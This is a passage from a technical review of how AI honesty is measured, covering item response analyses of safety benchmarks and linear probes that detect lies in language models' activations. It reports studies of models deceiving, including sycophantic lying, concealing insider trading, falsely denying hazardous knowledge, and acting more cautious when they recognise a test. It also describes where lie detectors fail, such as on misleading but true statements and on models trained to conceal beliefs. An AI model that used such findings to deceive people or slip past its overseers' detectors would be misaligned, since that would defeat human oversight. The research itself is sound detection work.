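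*An Overall Test of Pairwise Mean Conditional Covariances in IRT* describes two procedures that came from Stout's theory, DIMTEST and DETECT. DIMTEST divides the items into two subtests and checks whether items in the first are still correlated among test-takers with the same score on the second. Researchers could put the flattery items in the first subtest and the other honesty items in the second. Because DIMTEST pools many pairs of items, it can detect leftover correlations that are too small to notice in a single pair. DETECT searches for clusters of items, so researchers don't have to propose them first.

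In the simulations in *An assessment of Stout's index of essential unidimensionality*, DIMTEST was dependable overall, but sensitive to whether strength on one dimension can compensate for weakness on another. The two-variable formula above assumes that it can. Admitting ignorance may not allow such compensation, because even a candid model has to notice that it doesn't know something before it can say so.

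### Eight safety benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies item response models to 5,255 items from eight benchmarks. The researchers collected answers from 192 language models and scored them using each benchmark's own method. Their analysis of dimensions uses the 134 language models with a valid score on every item.

They fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave every language model eight ability estimates, and then ran a factor analysis on those estimates. As a check, they fitted models with one to four dimensions directly to the individual answers, allowing every item to depend on every dimension. In the table, the variance explained comes from the factor analysis and the other two columns come from the direct fit. Held-out log-likelihood measures how well a model predicts the answers of language models left out of the fitting, and higher is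 better. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, balances fit against the number of parameters, and lower is better.

| Dimensions | Variance explained (%) | Held-out log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | −281,521 | 582,104 |
| 2 | 69 | −266,803 | 570,869 |
| 3 | 77 | −260,009 | 573,025 |
| 4 | not reported | −257,724 | 582,976 |

Two dimensions did better than one on every measure, but the evidence for a third is mixed. In the factor analysis, a single factor fitted badly (RMSEA 0.32). The CFI was too low with two factors (0.88) and excellent with three (0.97), but the RMSEA did not show a close fit for any number of factors tested. Parallel analysis kept two or three factors, depending on the version.

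BIC selects two dimensions because a third adds about 5,050 parameters. With 134 models, each parameter adds log 134, or about 4.9, to the penalty. The extra penalty of about 24,700 exceeds the improvement in fit, which is only about 22,600. Held-out prediction has no penalty for parameters and keeps improving up to four dimensions, though by less each time. The differences per answer are small. We calculate that the typical probability given to the answer that occurred rose from 66.0 per cent with one dimension to 67.4 with two, 68.1 with three and 68.4 with four. The researchers regard only the finding of at least two dimensions as robust, and use three to describe the results.

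| Factor | Benchmarks | Correlations between them |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | 0.89 for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench; −0.67 to −0.77 for each with OR-Bench-Hard |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 0.52 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.58 |

OR-Bench-Hard gives higher scores to models that answer harmless requests that look harmful, so a model that refuses more requests of every kind does better on HarmBench and worse on OR-Bench-Hard. Refusal strictness correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm but at only 0.01 with truthfulness. A developer could therefore make a model much stricter without making it more truthful.

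But that figure describes the factors, and individual tests can behave differently. AHB, which tests refusal across different writing styles, belongs to the refusal factor but correlates at −0.56 with TruthfulQA. If each test depended on only one of two independent factors, that correlation would be close to zero.

### What the truthfulness factor measures

The truthfulness factor is narrower than its name suggests. It rests on TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The two benchmarks correlate at 0.52, so they share something, but it is hard to tell what from only two tests. One possibility is general knowledge, since TruthfulQA scores rose strongly with capability in the earlier study of 26 chat models. None of the eight benchmarks here is a capability test. The researchers describe their factor names as summaries of the results, not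 necessarily validated constructs.

TruthfulQA scores are also noisy. When the researchers asked the same hosted models the same questions again, the result changed on a median of 25 per cent of TruthfulQA items, compared with 2.8 per cent for Do-Not-Answer. They scored TruthfulQA with a program that measures how similar an answer is to reference answers and applies a threshold, so a small change in wording can turn a pass into a fail.

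If two runs disagree on 25 per cent of items, the variance between runs is 0.125 per item, half the maximum possible for a pass-or-fail score. Over 817 items, this adds only about 1.2 percentage points of standard error to a model's total score, so it probably doesn't explain why truthfulness looks separate from refusal. But this variance greatly weakens the correlations between individual items, which researchers would need to find several dimensions within TruthfulQA.

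The most important limitation is that none of the eight benchmarks measures lying under pressure, sycophancy or concealment. The study separates truthfulness from refusal, but it doesn't test whether truthfulness is a single dimension.

### An audit of HarmBench

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the tendency to refuse harmful requests is a single attribute, and its method would also suit honesty. On three of the four data sets considered, models passed between 92 and 94 per cent of the items, which left too little variation to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, 81 models passed 67 per cent of 398 items. These items are direct requests, requests with a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

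Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers, fitted each item response model to the rest, and measured how well it predicted the hidden ones. Their main measure was log-loss, where lower is better. The best one-dimensional model scored 0.322, and a model with a separate dimension for each kind of item scored 0.258. The second model did better in all five random splits of the data. The difference in log-loss is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the actual answer from 72 to 77 per cent.

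The copyright items alone could have caused this result, because reproducing a protected text depends partly on whether the model has memorised it. The copyright dimension correlated at 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two, which correlated at 0.79 with each other. Stewart and colleagues therefore removed the copyright items and repeated the comparison. Two dimensions still predicted better than one, but the gap in log-loss fell from 0.064 to 0.015.

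This second result is less secure because the repeat used the two-parameter version of the one-dimensional model, which had done much worse on the full data (0.470) than the simpler Rasch model (0.330). Its worse score suggests overfitting or a problem with the fitting procedure. A one-dimensional Rasch model might have closed some of the remaining gap.

The audit also tests measurement invariance, which means that an item relates to the latent variable in the same way in every group. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal and found 13 items that one developer's models still passed more often. When they instead matched models on their scores for each kind of item, only one such item remained. We would expect this if the overall score mixes several attributes and the developers differ in their strengths. But matching on the narrower scores may also have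 hidden real differences between the developers, and the comparison included only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models.

### An item-level study of honesty

A similar study of honesty could use about 100 items for each of the five behaviours that a fair set of honesty tests should cover, from lying under pressure to concealment. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes sets of items for related tendencies, including suggestibility items, which test whether a model changes a correct answer under social pressure, and self-model items, which test whether it describes its own limitations accurately.

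Each item should concern a different fact, so that a gap in a model's knowledge doesn't create correlations between items that test different behaviours. Researchers should score each behaviour in at least two ways, include a separate capability test, and give each model every item several times within a short period. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, one hosted model's results changed on 33.6 per cent of TruthfulQA items over two months, whereas ordinary variation would have changed about 2 per cent.

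The researchers could then fit a bifactor model to the individual answers, with capability added:

P = σ(a_g θ_g + a_s θ_s + a_c C + d)

Here θ_g is general honesty, θ_s is the tendency specific to that item's behaviour, and C is the capability score. If truthfulness is one dimension, the specific discriminations a_s should be close to zero, and adding them shouldn't improve predictions. Researchers should also fit a model with five correlated dimensions and no general one. Correlations near 1 would support a single dimension, and those near 0.3 would be strong evidence against it. At about 0.8, as with direct and contextual requests in HarmBench, an overall score would be informative but would hide some real differences.

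To test these predictions fairly, researchers should leave out all of a developer's models at once. Stewart and colleagues hid single answers, while the study of eight benchmarks left out randomly chosen models. In both cases, an extra dimension could improve predictions just by capturing the similarity between related models.

Item-level data can also reveal some models that behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. A statistic that measures how improbable a model's answers are, given its overall ability, flagged at least 80 per cent of runs in which the model was extra cautious on only some items. It flagged 35 per cent of runs in which the model was extra cautious throughout, because those answers look like an ordinary model's with a higher score.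 These models were following instructions, and a model that had learned to hide its behaviour might be harder to catch.

### Few models and many items

The main statistical difficulty is having many more items than models. The largest direct fit to the eight benchmarks had about 25,000 parameters and only 134 models. With so few models, an item can appear to discriminate sharply by chance. The researchers split their models in half, chose the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half, and refitted them in the other. These items kept only 28 per cent of their discrimination. When the researchers added priors that pulled extreme estimates towards typical values, the figure rose to 68 per cent.

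Assigning each item to one dimension in advance also helps. In the HarmBench audit, the three-dimensional model with fixed assignments had 1,039 parameters and a log-loss of 0.258. When every item could depend on all three dimensions, the model had 2,631 parameters and predicted worse, with a log-loss of 0.284. For 500 honesty items and five dimensions, fixed assignments would reduce the item parameters from about 3,000 to 1,000.

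Faulty items can look like evidence of another dimension. In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) list faults including wrong answer keys, bad grading, ambiguous wording and items that test something unintended. For example, a sycophancy item in which the user is right would penalise models for correctly changing their answer, and might correlate negatively with the other items. Truong and colleagues used unusual correlations to flag items in nine benchmarks, and experts confirmed flaws in up to 84 per cent of the flagged items. Researchers should read a suspicious item and find a flaw before removing it, because removing items only for low correlations may remove the evidence for a second dimension.

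Hardy and colleagues also suggest that one dimension may dominate language models' test results because the models all learn mainly by predicting internet text. The eight safety benchmarks are evidence against this for safety behaviour, since one factor explained less than half the variance. One dimension could still dominate honesty results, but if it came from this shared training, it might reflect general capability, so the study needs a separate capability test.

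Adding items makes each model's score more precise, but it doesn't make up for having too few models. With 134 independent models, an estimated correlation of 0.80 between two honesty dimensions would have a 95 per cent interval of 0.73 to 0.85 at best. If similarities within model families reduced the effective number of models to 40, the interval would run from 0.65 to 0.89, which is consistent with both clearly separate behaviours and nearly identical ones.

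## Testing whether a probe trained on one kind of falsehood detects others

Claim (c) is that one direction in the activations separates true from false, or honest from dishonest, in every domain. Researchers need data from inside a model to test this, because test scores can't show whether the model represents a flattering lie and a false statement about geography in the same way. The usual method is to train a probe on one kind of falsehood and check whether it detects others.

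### Building a transfer table

Researchers first choose several domains, such as simple factual statements, sycophantic answers and denials of knowledge. For each domain, they collect honest and dishonest examples that are otherwise as similar as possible, run them through the model, and record the activations at one layer. Ying and colleagues used layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers and averaged the activations over the tokens (words or parts of words) in each answer.

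They then fit a linear probe for each domain:

P(lie) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the probe's direction, b is a constant, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in item response models. A probe for Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 weights, but most of the domains in this study have only about 1,200 examples, so many different directions can separate the training data perfectly. To limit this problem, researchers penalise large weights and test each probe on examples left out of its training.

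The results go into a table with training domains as rows, test domains as columns and an AUROC in each cell. The diagonal shows how well a probe detects the kind of falsehood it was trained on, and the other cells show how well it transfers to other kinds. An AUROC far below 0.5 means the probe ranks honest statements above lies, so its direction is informative but has the wrong sign.

A high score on the diagonal could in principle come from the probe alone rather than from what the model has learned. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked this by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Four kinds of probe then scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

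### Negated sentences and a second direction

Early probes seemed to transfer well. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks on a model's activations for statements about five topics, such as animals and companies, and these probes could usually distinguish true statements from false ones on a sixth topic. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

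Accuracy was 81 to 83 per cent on ordinary scientific facts but 37 to 41 per cent on negated ones, depending on the layer. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18 per cent on the negated facts, because it would misclassify every negated sentence whose affirmative version it had classified correctly. These probes scored higher than that, so they partly accounted for negation.

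Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative versions of the same facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not more generally. But negated sentences made up only about 3 per cent of the new training data, so this was a weak test of whether affirmative and negated sentences share a direction.

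Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained the failure with two directions. On their account, a statement's activations are roughly

h = c + t·u + t·p·v

where c depends on the topic, t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Direction u separates true from false in the same order whether or not the sentence contains a negation. Direction v also separates them, but the order reverses in negated sentences.

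A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns the direction u + v, but true and false negated sentences differ along u − v. If u and v are at right angles, the dot product of these two directions is |u|² − |v|². The probe's accuracy on negated sentences is therefore at chance when u and v are equally long, and below chance when v is longer. If the training data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, v cancels out and the probe can find u.

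*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to turn this into a classifier. Researchers subtract the average activations, then use ordinary linear regression on the truth labels to find a truth direction. A logistic regression finds a polarity direction, which separates affirmative from negated sentences. The classifier uses each statement's position along both directions, so it can set a different cut-off for negated sentences. *Truth is Universal* reports 94 per cent accuracy on simple statements and 95 per cent on more complex lies. It also reports the same two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B.

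Psychologists have a similar problem with people who tend to agree with questionnaire items regardless of their content. Suppose a person's level of a trait is T and their tendency to agree is A. An ordinary item measures T + A, and a reverse-worded item, once reverse-scored, measures T − A. If every item has ordinary wording, A looks like part of the trait. With equal numbers of both kinds, A cancels out of the total but still makes items worded in the same direction correlate, which produces a method factor. Similarly, reverse-scored items dominated the largest factor in GPT-4's answers to the HEXACO questionnaire.

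The comparison is imperfect because a tendency to agree carries no information about the trait, whereas v carries information about truth once we know whether the sentence contains a negation. Activations can therefore vary with truth along two dimensions even if one direction is enough to classify both affirmative and negated sentences.

How well probes handle negation also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues argue that the inconsistency comes from the weaker models rather than the probes. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and Bürger and colleagues' results for LLaMA2-13B suggest that a model can have a direction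 common to affirmative and negated statements even when a probe trained only on affirmative ones misses it.

### Training on many tasks

If narrow training data cause probes to miss a general direction, more varied data should help. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a linear probe on TruthfulQA alone. It classified 82 per cent of other TruthfulQA answers correctly, but only 54 per cent of answers in eight other datasets. Asking the model whether an answer was correct worked better on those eight datasets, at 63 per cent.

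They then trained probes on more than 40 datasets, including question answering and turning tables into text. Accuracy on types of task left out of training rose to about 70 per cent. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples in each, since an average of ten per dataset was enough for good performance. The improvement suggests that the tasks share some information about correctness, though 70 per cent is still far from reliable.

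This is weaker evidence for a single direction than the word "hyperplane" suggests. The probe combined separately weighted activations from several places in the model, so the result doesn't establish one direction at any one layer. For many datasets, GPT-4-turbo wrote the wrong answers while the correct ones came from the original data, so a probe could partly rely on differences in style. The labels also record whether an answer is correct, not whether the model believes it.

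### Five types of truth and two types of lie

Ying and colleagues tested transfer over a wider range. Their five truth types are definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. For the first four, Gemini 3 Pro wrote true claims and then false versions, mixing negations, changed quantities and substituted facts so that no single form of wording would identify a falsehood. Each ethical example describes an action, followed by the model's answer that it is or isn't wrong.

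Every probe scored above 0.95 in its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four; one trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. These probes also transferred to some existing tests of deception, such as a scenario in which a model conceals insider trading. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and type of probe that gave the best transfer among the truth types, so the scores for that transfer may be slightly inflated.

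Sycophantic lying was an exception. Probes trained on other domains scored near chance on it (about 0.55), although they did better in base models, before assistant training. A probe trained on sycophantic lies also transferred poorly, scoring 0.60 on definitions. However, a probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each one as the best individual probe.

### When a true statement counts as a lie

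Ying and colleagues call their second type of lie expectation-inverted. They placed true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A user would then expect falsehoods, so the researchers labelled the true statements as lies and the false ones as honest.

Probes trained on other domains scored about 0.55 on this set as well. The probe trained on the inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, well below chance. With its sign reversed, it would have scored about 0.72, so it had partly learned ordinary truth and falsehood with the labels swapped.

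The inverted set uses a different definition of lying more than it tests truthfulness. A model that says Paris is in France while playing a dishonest character fails to follow an instruction, but it doesn't contradict its belief, so it isn't lying by MASK's definition. A perfect detector of false statements would score 0 on this set because every "lie" in it is true. A probe's failure on the set is therefore poor evidence that honesty has several dimensions.

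The set still helps show what a probe measures. Scores near 0.55 suggest that the instruction changed the activations so much that ordinary truth probes could no longer separate true statements from false ones. The joint probe is more informative because it has to place true statements on the honest side in ordinary conversation and on the lying side in this set, which a direction for factual truth alone could not do. It might use a feature for whether a statement is what the context calls for, or combine separate features for different contexts.

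### What poor transfer and a good joint probe can mean

A simple calculation shows why neither result settles how many dimensions there are. Suppose lies in domain A differ from honest statements along one direction, and lies in domain B differ along another at right angles to it. In each domain, the average positions of honest statements and lies on the relevant direction are 1 and −1. Positions on both directions also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a probe's AUROC is

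Φ(d / (s√2))

where d is the distance between the two averages along the probe's direction, s is the standard deviation along it, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value.

On the domain a probe was trained on, d is 2 and s is 0.5, so the AUROC is Φ(2.83) = 0.998. On the other domain, d is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5. A joint probe can add the two positions. In either domain d is still 2, because only one of the positions depends on honesty, but the random variation from both raises s to 0.71, so the AUROC is Φ(2) = 0.977. The last column below shows a third domain, C, with its own direction at right angles to the first two.

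| Training data | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.5 |

The sum works on both A and B even though transfer between them is poor, so poor transfer doesn't rule out a common direction. The joint probe's success also doesn't prove that honesty is one dimension, because the example contains two separate features.

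The same activations also fit a description with a genuine shared feature. On the direction halfway between the original two, honest statements score higher than lies in both domains. On a second direction, at right angles to the halfway one, they score higher in A and lower in B. Bürger and colleagues proposed this structure for affirmative and negated sentences. With only two domains, one shared direction plus one that reverses and two unrelated directions are descriptions of the same data that differ only in the choice of axes.

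A third domain, C, can help distinguish a general feature from one shared only by A and B, because only a general feature should also work on C. Researchers should therefore add a row to the transfer table for probes trained on every domain except the one they are tested on. Comparing the probes' directions, or removing them from the activations, can provide further evidence.

The summed probe's AUROC also depends on the number of domains. With ten unrelated directions and the same random variation (a standard deviation of 0.5), it would fall to 0.81. With a standard deviation of 0.25, it would be 0.96. Individual probes would score close to 1 in both cases, so their AUROCs give little indication of how well a summed probe should do. Ying and colleagues' joint probe scored much higher than 0.81 across ten datasets. This might suggest that some of the datasets share a direction, but a sum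 of unrelated directions could also score well above 0.81 if the random variation were smaller. Ying and colleagues also warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

### One deception probe or several

To detect deception rather than factual errors, researchers often train probes on instruction pairs. They place the same statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and train the probe to tell the two cases apart. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used this method on Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would learn from the instruction rather than from whether the statement turned out to be true.

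They wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and many general instructions to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on ten datasets, mostly from MASK and Liars' Bench. The average AUROC was 0.689 with a standard instruction pair, 0.721 with the best single probe, which they chose using a small validation set, and 0.797 with the best deception-specific probe for each dataset.

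The larger gain is an upper estimate, because the researchers picked the best of many probes after seeing the results on the same data. Three of the ten datasets account for more than half of the gain. On one MASK dataset, a probe for lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697, while on the convincing game the AUROC barely changed from 0.984.

Some of the specialisation seems real. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also ranked first on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance. On artificial examples of each type of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases, but it was among the top three in only eight. The scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration and forgery were strongly correlated, which suggests there are fewer than 16 separate directions. But probes could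 agree because they respond to the same features of style, so these correlations don't establish a shared feature for deception.

Even matched probes did much worse than probes trained directly on the test datasets, which scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The gap arises because it is hard to find the right direction without examples of the particular lie, not because the activations lack linear information.

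One error resembles the inverted set. Natarajan and colleagues had the model play a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asked whether the company had known about software problems with the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. They suggest that this probe may respond when a model departs from what its role calls for, while a probe for overt lies depends more on whether the answer is correct.

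### When a probe ranks honest answers above lies

Some of the worst failures occur on Liars' Bench's harm-pressure knowledge report dataset, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Moustafa and colleagues trained several kinds of probe on fabrications and tested them on this dataset with Mistral-Small-3.1. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.12 and 0.19. A probe trained on part of the same dataset, using the model's activations after a follow-up question about deception, reached about 0.95.

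Moustafa and colleagues found that using a probe with separate truth and polarity directions didn't help. It scored 0.14 and 0.15 at the two layers they tested. They separately trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three. The mixture was not the best training data for any of the four test datasets, and omissions alone worked best on the knowledge report. The researchers suggest that the model represents a direct fabrication in the opposite way to a false denial of hazardous knowledge.

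*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), a later study, points to a simpler explanation. It tested directions derived from role-play. To find one, researchers have a model play deceptive and honest characters, then subtract its average activations for the honest characters from those for the deceptive ones. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt a direction that Mahadik and Skapars had published earlier in 2026, built another from sycophantic and anti-sycophantic characters, and trained ordinary probes on each dataset.

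The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The first results column averages the AUROCs of the probes trained on each of the other datasets. The last row contains instruction pairs.

| Test dataset | Probes from other datasets, layer 40 | Published direction, layer 20 | Published direction, layer 40 | Sycophancy direction, layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.787 | 0.940 | 0.865 | 0.998 |
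| Harm-pressure choice | 0.571 | 0.717 | 0.581 | 0.751 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.584 | 0.148 | 0.593 | 0.167 |
| Insider trading | 0.800 | 0.988 | 0.979 | 0.985 |
| Instructed deception | 0.827 | 0.959 | 0.974 | 0.948 |
| Instruction pairs | 0.824 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

At layer 20, the published direction ranked honest answers above lies on the knowledge report dataset, with an AUROC of 0.148. But 125 of the dataset's 139 lies deny knowledge, compared with only 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. Just checking whether an answer denies knowledge, without using the activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916.

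Almost any direction that responds to the wording of a denial will therefore produce an extreme score, high or low depending on the direction's sign. At layer 40, about one random direction in 40 scored above 0.926. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x, so about one in 40 should also score below 0.074. If random directions vary as much at layer 20, a score of 0.148 is within the range expected by chance. This score is weak evidence that the model represents these lies in the opposite way to other lies.

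Al Zami and colleagues controlled for wording by comparing only answers that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." On these, the published direction scored 0.715 at layer 40, still within the range of random directions. They got better results with a direction for knowledge, which they found by writing the same denial after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer, then taking the difference in average activations. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical answers, while random directions scored at most 0.733. A similar test succeeded on Mistral, narrowly succeeded on Qwen and failed on Gemma.

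Lies about knowledge may therefore differ from honest denials mainly in what the model knows, rather than along a general direction for deception. The evidence is incomplete because the lies and honest denials answered different questions, so the direction may partly reflect differences between the questions.

The sycophancy direction scores surprisingly high on most of the other datasets, even though none of the characters used to derive it is explicitly deceptive. This doesn't contradict Ying and colleagues, whose sycophancy probe was trained on real changes of answer. Characters such as a flatterer and a critic also differ in manner, and that difference may happen to match how the model's manner changes when it lies.

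### What the shared direction might detect

Some information transfers to datasets left out of training. When Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on every dataset except the one they were testing, the average AUROC was 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset. Without the knowledge report, the 0.850 average rises to 0.915. Completely unrelated directions would have given about 0.5.

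However, the feature that transfers between datasets may not be dishonesty. In four of the six datasets, the prompt encourages or instructs the model to lie, and probes trained on a single dataset average between 0.79 and 0.83 on those four. In the two harm-pressure datasets, the model lies without being told to, and the averages are only 0.57 and 0.58. The shared direction might partly detect a request for deception. But both harm-pressure datasets concern hazardous subjects, so the difference could come from the topic instead.

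More flexible detectors than probes have a similar problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to produce text art also worked on deliberately bad chess moves, where the model again understates its ability, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. Surface similarity between lies predicted transfer better than the researchers' own categories did. Some of the labels were uncertain, though, and about a quarter changed when another model reviewed them.

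Cooney and colleagues' study of 31 models fits the idea that detectors partly rely on the prompt. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, all four detectors in the study worked better on more capable models when a prompt led the model to lie. But every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to conceal a belief. Those models may differ in other ways, so the drop doesn't show that the prompt alone explains why the detectors did well on prompted lies.

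Nearly all of these tests also assume that a deceptive model states something false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false. A truth probe could classify every such statement correctly and still miss the deception. If truthfulness includes not concealing information, the transfer table needs a column for misleading but true statements, with candid answers that are also true as the honest examples.

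## Comparing and removing truth directions inside a model

A transfer table shows which probes work on which domains, but not how many directions produce the pattern. Researchers try to count the directions by comparing those the probes found, or by removing one from the activations and checking whether a new probe can still separate true statements from false ones.

### The angle between two probes

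The standard measure of similarity between two directions, w₁ and w₂, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ · w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|)

It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) calculated the cosine similarity between probes that predict whether a model has answered a question correctly, so their results concern accuracy rather than honesty. They trained a probe on each of seven question sets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which both test factual recall, had a cosine above 0.7 and worked well on each other's questions. Across all pairs, the cosine between two probes had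 a correlation of 0.59 with how well they worked on each other's questions.

Azizian and colleagues call a cosine below 0.5 near-orthogonal, though 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Qwen's activations have 3,584 entries per layer, and two random directions in a space of that size almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is far too large to be chance. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower cosines between the directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA. Across five models, no pair had a cosine above 0.31, and most were within 0.17 of zero.

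Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which set most of their weights to zero. Most pairs shared less than 15 per cent of their activations. This is weak evidence of separate truth features, because when several activations carry the same information, a sparse probe may use only one of them. Two probes could therefore use different activations and still give almost the same scores.

Their transfer results are more convincing. Probes trained on six of the question sets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it directly. The best weighted sum of the six separate directions also did worse than the directly trained probe. However, a comparison at one layer can miss similarities, since Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks.

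### The Mahalanobis cosine is a correlation

The ordinary cosine weights every axis of the activation space equally, although activations vary much more along some axes than others. Two probes can therefore have a cosine of zero and still rank texts almost identically. Suppose there are two uncorrelated axes with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and the probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their cosine is zero, but nearly all the variation in both probes' scores comes from the first axis, so the scores correlate at (1 − 0.01) / (1 + 0.01) = 0.98.

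Ying and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3.3-70B. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, including some with excellent transfer, such as definitions and empirical facts. They estimate that their activations effectively vary along fewer than 100 dimensions, out of 8,192. They therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine, which gives more weight to the directions in which the data vary:

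cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, a table of how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together.

The Mahalanobis cosine equals the Pearson correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. The variance of the first probe's scores is w₁ᵀΣw₁, and the covariance of the two probes' scores is w₁ᵀΣw₂. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives both the correlation and the cosine. Researchers can therefore compute the cosine by scoring the texts with both probes and correlating the scores.

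If researchers score one collection of texts with every probe, the table of Mahalanobis cosines is an ordinary correlation matrix, with probes as the tests and texts as the test-takers. They can then factor-analyse it like any other. Ying and colleagues' table would need recalculating first, because it uses a different covariance matrix for each test domain. The choice of texts can also change the number of factors. A collection of only geography sentences might show one factor where a mixture of geography and flattery would show two.

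Probes can also agree for reasons unrelated to truth, such as sensitivity to a formal style. Researchers can check for this by calculating the correlation between probes separately for true texts and for false ones. If two probes have only truth in common, both correlations should be near zero. This condition is called local independence, with the truth label as the latent variable. Over a balanced set of true and false texts, two probes that each have an AUROC of 0.92 and share only truth should correlate at about 0.5. A much higher correlation would mean that they also share something else.

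### How much of the prediction is true by definition

Ying and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis cosine between probes predicted transfer across domains almost perfectly. For each pair of domains, they compared a probe trained on one domain with a reference probe trained on the other. The Mahalanobis cosine explained 98 per cent of the variance in the first probe's AUROC on the second domain, while the ordinary cosine explained 56 per cent.

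Most of this result follows from the definitions. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, show why. As in the earlier transfer example, a probe with normally distributed scores has an AUROC of Φ(z / √2), where z is the distance between its average scores for true and false texts divided by the standard deviation within each group. If there are also equal numbers of true and false texts, and the reference probe separates its own domain almost perfectly, then

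cos_Σ ≈ z / √(4 + z²)

This expression is also the correlation between the probe's scores and the truth labels. A nearly perfect reference probe gives almost the same information as the labels, so agreeing with it is almost the same as being right. Both measures depend only on z and curve in similar ways, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

| z | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Straight-line prediction |
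|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

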